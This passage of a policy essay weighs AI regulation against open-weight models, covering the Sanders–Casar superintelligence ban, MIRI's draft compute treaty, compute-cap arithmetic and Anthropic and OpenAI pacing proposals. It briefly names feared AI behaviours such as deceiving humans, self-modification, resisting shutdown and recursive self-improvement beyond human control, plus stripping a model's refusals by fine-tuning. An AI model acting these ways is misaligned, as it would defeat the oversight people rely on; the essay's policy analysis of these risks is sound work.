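A company can also finish its own tests and marketing during those 21 days, so the real delay may be shorter. The voluntary framework allows the government up to 30 days, and the June order kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks without a published standard. An American firm might prefer a short, fixed wait to these conditions.

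Sacks has a stronger case against a rule that lets officials block a model until they are satisfied. Some versions of Anthropic's framework could work this way, since an agency could forbid new releases until a violation was corrected. But without a power to block, if the NSA found on day 20 that an open-weight model could shut down hospitals, Warner's bill would let the developer publish it on day 22. The government could still ask the developer of a closed model to add safeguards later, but for open weights, advice that nobody has to follow may achieve very little. A short automatic deadline, which officials could extend for a model that has failed a specific test, would keep the wait short for everyone else.

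### What remains of the complaint about open source

The claim that regulation will end open source is much weaker when made about these laws than it was about the first draft of SB 1047. None of them restricts papers or training libraries. A student with a small model has no obligations under them, and apart from the uncertainty about fine-tuning, the same is true of nearly everyone who shares models on Hugging Face. SB 53 and RAISE also let a large company publish a frontier model's weights if it completes the required paperwork.

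The dispute is now about companies near the threshold. An open-weight start-up that succeeds will eventually earn $500 million and take on the duties of a large developer. That is not obviously unfair, since a company of that size can afford a safety team. But the start-up's tests may show a dangerous ability that a closed competitor could control with filters. SB 53 and RAISE require disclosure and largely leave open what should happen next. Any law that allows regulators to stop a release has to settle this, and the result will often be worse for open weights, however high the threshold.

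Revenue thresholds also tend to exempt open developers for longer, because a company that gives its model away usually earns less from it than one that sells access. Supporters of open source may welcome this as a way to encourage sharing. People worried about misuse will notice that some of the releases that nobody can undo then face the least regulation.

The FRONTIER Act can also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. If that company has no American offices or assets, a fine of $1 million a day is mostly symbolic. American open-weight developers would then follow rules that their main competitors could ignore, and users who wanted fewer restrictions could download the competitors' models.

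## Proposals to halt frontier development

The laws in the previous section would all let a large company keep building more capable models as long as it tested them and reported the results. But on September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses people and pause work on the most advanced models. Other campaigners have drafted a treaty with a similar aim, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed slowing down. None of these proposals targets open weights, though some people who want a halt think it can't last unless governments also control open models, or even research.

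### What the Act would stop

The lawmakers want to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the announcement, define superintelligence in two ways:

- a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks;
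- a system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

Nobody could develop or deploy either kind.

The first definition doesn't specify which humans a system is compared with. The best current models already program and translate better than the average adult, so on a literal reading the law might ban products on sale today. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban might not apply to anything for years. The bill as introduced seems a little narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which leaves out one that only equals it. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly. A regulator would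 have to infer that ability from others it can measure, such as hacking or persuasion.

The bill also lists some of these other abilities as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Roll Call describes systems with these characteristics as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. A ban on precursors might cover models like that one, whereas a duty to watch for them would not remove any model from sale.

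The pause has a clearer trigger. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. Any company that builds or sells such systems would also need a charter from the department. This is much like the licensing Altman asked for in 2023, except that nobody could train a large model until the department was ready. If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could last for years, though the companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for the money.

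The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

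Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026) points out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that has failed to agree on much milder rules.

### What the Act would mean for open work

Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't mention research papers, source code or open weights. The pause depends on compute, so a university could keep publishing new training methods, and programmers could keep sharing the software that runs them. A developer planning to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to wait, whether it meant to sell access or give the weights away. The bill has no revenue threshold, so the pause would also cover the open-weight start-up that the California and New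 York laws mostly leave alone.

Three parts of the bill could nevertheless affect open weights more than closed ones. One is the phrase "can easily be modified" in the first definition. A model that falls just short of the definition already counts as superintelligent if cheap fine-tuning would make it qualify. The developer of a closed model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it and argue that modification isn't easy. An open-weight developer can't argue this, because anyone can try to fine-tune the model.

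The charter is another way to restrict open-weight models. A company that rents out a model it downloaded is arguably selling advanced AI, even though it trained nothing. Most people use the largest open-weight models through such companies, so the department could restrict those models without any rule on downloading.

The order to destroy superintelligent systems also assumes that somebody controls every copy, which nobody does once a model is published.

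As with the FRONTIER Act, it is unclear whether the bill would cover somebody who spends $240 fine-tuning a downloaded model that is above the threshold. Because the bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, hobbyists would need a clear minimum even more than under the FRONTIER Act.

### A treaty that also limits research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long warned that a superintelligent system could kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed but monitored. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit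 of 10²³ operations.

To enforce these caps, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 16 would take roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Someone who wanted to break the cap in secret would therefore need many more chips, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding them.

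The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on better training algorithms and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. The ban would apply to doing the research as well as publishing it.

| Activity | Operations | Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university trains a 7-billion-parameter model | 1.7 × 10²³ | Allowed | Allowed, with monitoring |
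| A developer trains the invented 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A company trains a 400-billion-parameter model, open or closed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden until the department has set its rules | Forbidden |
| A stranger removes an existing model's refusals | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | Unclear if the original is above 10²⁵ | Below the limit on further training |
| A university group finds a way to train language models with half the compute | Very few | Allowed | Probably forbidden |

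American export rules allow the group in the last row to publish its method worldwide because the work is fundamental research. MIRI's draft treats the same paper as dangerous, for arithmetical reasons.

### Why a cap on compute leads to limits on research

A compute cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, not what the model can do. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

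Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach with present methods, and that the treaty caps training at 10²⁴. The cap then leaves a safety margin of 100. If methods improve threefold each year, the compute needed after *n* years is:

10²⁶ ÷ 3ⁿ

After four years, the compute needed to train the dangerous model falls to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the cap. After five, it falls to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer can lawfully build the model. Sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in about two years. If limits on research held the yearly improvement in training efficiency to a factor of 1.3, the compute needed would stay above the cap for almost 18 years.

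Governments could lower the cap instead, but to keep a margin of 100 after five years, they would have to lower it to 4.1 × 10²¹ operations. O'Brien and colleagues used more than five times that much to train each of the small models in their safety research on filtering training data. A treaty would therefore have to either restrict research or eventually forbid universities to train small models. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research, which at least keeps existing uses of AI legal.

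The calculation probably overstates how quickly a cap would fail. The benefits of some improvements appear only in very large training runs, so banning those runs would slow progress on methods. Fewer companies would also have a reason to fund the work. But researchers would still have the ideas that nobody had yet tried at scale, and one surprising discovery could use up several years of the margin.

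### The price of restricting research

Chips are large, expensive and made by few companies, but an algorithm may fit on a page. Testing an algorithm can also take very little computing. A cluster of 16 H100 chips could match the training run in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, in about 18 minutes. A cluster of that size is small enough to escape monitoring.

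So inspectors would have to watch people instead of machines. MIRI's draft proposes measures such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. These might work in a company with hundreds of employees, where somebody would probably talk, but they would work badly for two people working on their own. They may also become less effective everywhere as AI systems do more of the research, leaving fewer people to interview.

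Officials would also have to decide which research to ban. A method that makes training cheaper for a chatbot may do the same for a model that analyzes X-rays. Safety research is also hard to separate, because discovering how a model stores facts may reveal how to make it store more. A cautious review board would forbid some papers that would have made AI safer and might take months to review the rest.

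In the United States, courts would probably treat a ban on publishing papers about efficient training as a prior restraint. The government can argue that a particular model would cause direct and immediate damage, but a paper on training methods does no damage until somebody spends a great deal of money applying it. The government could more easily enforce secrecy on researchers who had agreed to it in exchange for funding.

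Closed companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a rule that only stopped publication would take knowledge away from universities and small companies while the largest laboratories went on using theirs. MIRI's draft avoids this by forbidding the research itself, but that would mean policing what scientists investigate in private. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet and that new methods could make it less effective.

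### Whether stopping the frontier requires controls on open weights

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that a halt needs none of this. The post appeared on November 24 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. The writer, who posts under that name, thinks the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can control them. The remedy is "stopping frontier AI development", a specific demand that "does not require banning open weight models". danielms supports the Sanders–Casar bill.

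danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, which would lose its business under a ban, but readers can check the argument without relying on the writer's impartiality. danielms argues that today's open-weight models are not capable enough to improve themselves, that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for this, and that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead and "probably" pulling further away.

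Hedlin wrote in September that the gap was narrowing, and Raschka put it at about three months. These claims seem to conflict with danielms's account, but both could be true. Hedlin and Raschka compare models that anyone can buy or download, while danielms compares open models with ones that companies keep for their own research. Outsiders have little means of checking danielms's account.

A short lag matters more once the halt begins. Suppose the closed companies stop on January 1 and the best open-weight developer, three months behind, continues at its usual speed. By April it has caught up, and by May it is ahead. A halt therefore has to cover open developers as well as closed ones. danielms can accept this, because a rule on large training runs applies to both without stopping anyone from sharing a finished model. Catching up might take longer than usual if Chinese developers owe much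 of their progress to distillation, because they would have no better models to copy.

Falling costs are a bigger problem for the argument, though they take longer to have an effect. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and methods improve threefold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model for about $400,000 after five years, even if chips never got cheaper. Hundreds of organizations could pay that. A regulator would then have to oversee universities and mid-sized businesses instead of a few companies, and some of them would want to publish their models.

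People can also improve models whose weights are already public. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model could not reason at length before answering. Early the next year, researchers published about 1,000 worked examples of such reasoning, and fine-tuning a model like Llama on them to give it this skill took very little computing power. A cap on training would not have prevented this unless it also blocked ordinary work. A halt would therefore not freeze the abilities of models that people had already downloaded, and those models would be more dangerous if companies had kept releasing them until the halt began.

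danielms is right about the immediate problem, then. A government could stop the largest training runs tomorrow without touching a single download. It would have to decide within a few years whether to regulate the release of weights as well, and a halt that bought time would be the period in which to do it.

*We need a hardware moratorium now* uses the same facts to argue instead for halting the supply of new chips. It argues that open models defeat all other approaches to safety because they catch up with the frontier within about a year and a half at most, and that chips are the only physical chokepoint because no open-weight developer can train a large model without them. Inspectors could verify a moratorium in China as well as in the United States, and nobody would need to review papers or delete files. However, it would also hold back everyone who needs more chips for harmless purposes,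 and it would not remove the chips already in use.

Sanders tried something similar in March, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Because the bill regulates construction, it would affect open and closed developers alike, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a larger model in its existing data centers.

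### Slowing down instead of stopping

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition for "pacing", which would slow development without ending it. According to notes quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman called the petition "very important" and told reporters that OpenAI had taken part in the "language". He also described open source as an important part of the ecosystem and said he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, depending on the version. The petition may influence the employees' own companies, but it has no force over anyone else, including the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models.

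Dario Amodei made more definite promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. As Gold (2026) recounts in *An open letter to Dario*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier developer. Altman agreed within hours. Evaluators could tell the public when a company ought to stop, though they don't slow development by themselves. If governments did as Amodei asked, open-weight developers at the frontier would also have to admit evaluators, but developers below the frontier would not.

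In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller experiments. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new model to speed up its own research. These measures bind only Anthropic, which has no open-weight models. In a December response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

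OpenAI's proposal, made the same day, would slow the growth of AI's abilities rather than delay the start of training runs. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

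This measure would be unusually easy to check for an open-weight model because anyone with the weights can run the calculation, whereas inspecting a closed model would require the company's help. But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learned from its main training on text, and developers can add a lot of capability afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on December 4 that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

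OpenAI's limits would apply only to the laboratories that agreed to them. An open-weight developer that agreed might not be affected for some months, since its models would still be below the limit. Once its models reached the limit, it would find the condition harder to meet than a closed rival would, and the same is true of the tests Amodei proposed in July. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, thinks that requiring those tests "amounts to a ban" and that people who advocate it should admit this.

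Gold proposes almost the reverse, a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic, for example, would have to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. Models used only internally would be exempt. Gold thinks this would slow frontier development more than evaluators could, because companies would find it much harder to recoup the cost of a model their competitors could download.

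Dean Ball of OpenAI had already criticized open weights as "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment. Stout replies that free models pose little threat as long as customers will pay extra for the best ones. That answers Ball, who was writing about open models that trail the frontier, but not Gold, because under Gold's law the free model would be the best one. Gold's plan might well slow investment, but it would do so by giving up control over each model that reached the public. A released model that could attack a hospital would be permanently available from its first day, and companies could still keep their strongest models for internal use, where the July break-ins began.

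### The case against a halt

Vague definitions do less harm when being covered by a law only means paperwork. A company unsure whether SB 53 covers it can publish a safety framework. A company unsure whether its model is superintelligent under the Sanders–Casar bill risks dissolution, and its engineers risk prison, so cautious lawyers would keep companies well short of anything that might qualify. Supporters may consider that an advantage, and they can also reply that the pause itself uses a numerical threshold, 10²⁵ operations, which a developer can check its plans against before it starts. The vagueness matters more for the permanent ban, and the new department could reduce it by publishing tests, as long as the law let developers rely on the results.

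The companies have accepted conditional halts before. A letter to them from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures, and Meta's 2025 promise to "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. The comparison with the bill is fair but incomplete, because those promises depended on what a company found in a particular model, whereas the bill would stop every large training run before anyone had assessed the model's risks.

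Many opponents worry more about other countries. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but its pause would begin in the United States without waiting for China. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Some people who fear superintelligence also have reservations about the bill. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

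Casar answered critics who want a treaty first by saying that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a reason for binding rules, but it leaves open what happens if Chinese developers carry on. A better answer is that they would be slower without American models to copy and have far fewer advanced chips. An American pause of a few months might therefore do little harm, and could show Beijing that Washington was serious. A pause of several years would very likely hand the frontier to Chinese companies, some of which would publish the weights. Americans could then download models more capable than any American company was allowed to build.

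A halt would also delay any good the next models might do. Casar stresses that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and says he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Geoff Ralston makes the same case at more length in *Stop!* (2026). Ralston once ran Y Combinator, the start-up investor that fought SB 1047, and now begs frontier developers to stop. He believes advanced AI will save lives but thinks specialized systems can do it, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He adds that businesses have barely begun to use existing models, so they still have plenty of economic benefit to gain without new ones.

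This argument is persuasive for tasks like predicting protein shapes, where a narrow model does better than a general one. It is less persuasive for work that draws on many fields, and a halt could deprive patients of cures that a stronger model might have helped to find. Ralston accepts such losses because he thinks humans could end up where chimpanzees are now, unable to take back control from a more intelligent species. The analogy shows how bad the outcome could be but not how likely the next training run is to cause it, and the case for a halt depends on both.

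A pause would also preserve the existing order among companies. Companies that had already trained models above 10²⁵ operations could apparently keep selling them, while a newcomer could not train a competitor. After the pause, one department would decide who received a charter. Howard's 2023 warning about the people who control licenses applies more strongly here, because this department could refuse to let a company develop a model at all.

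Sanders, by contrast, thinks a handful of chief executives are already writing their own rules, and that a superintelligence would give whichever of them built it far more power than a head start in selling chatbots would. A halt would keep anyone from gaining that power, but it would not loosen the leading companies' hold on the present market. Freely available models below the threshold would be among the few sources of competition left. People who support a halt because they worry about the power of large companies therefore have a particular reason not to restrict those models.
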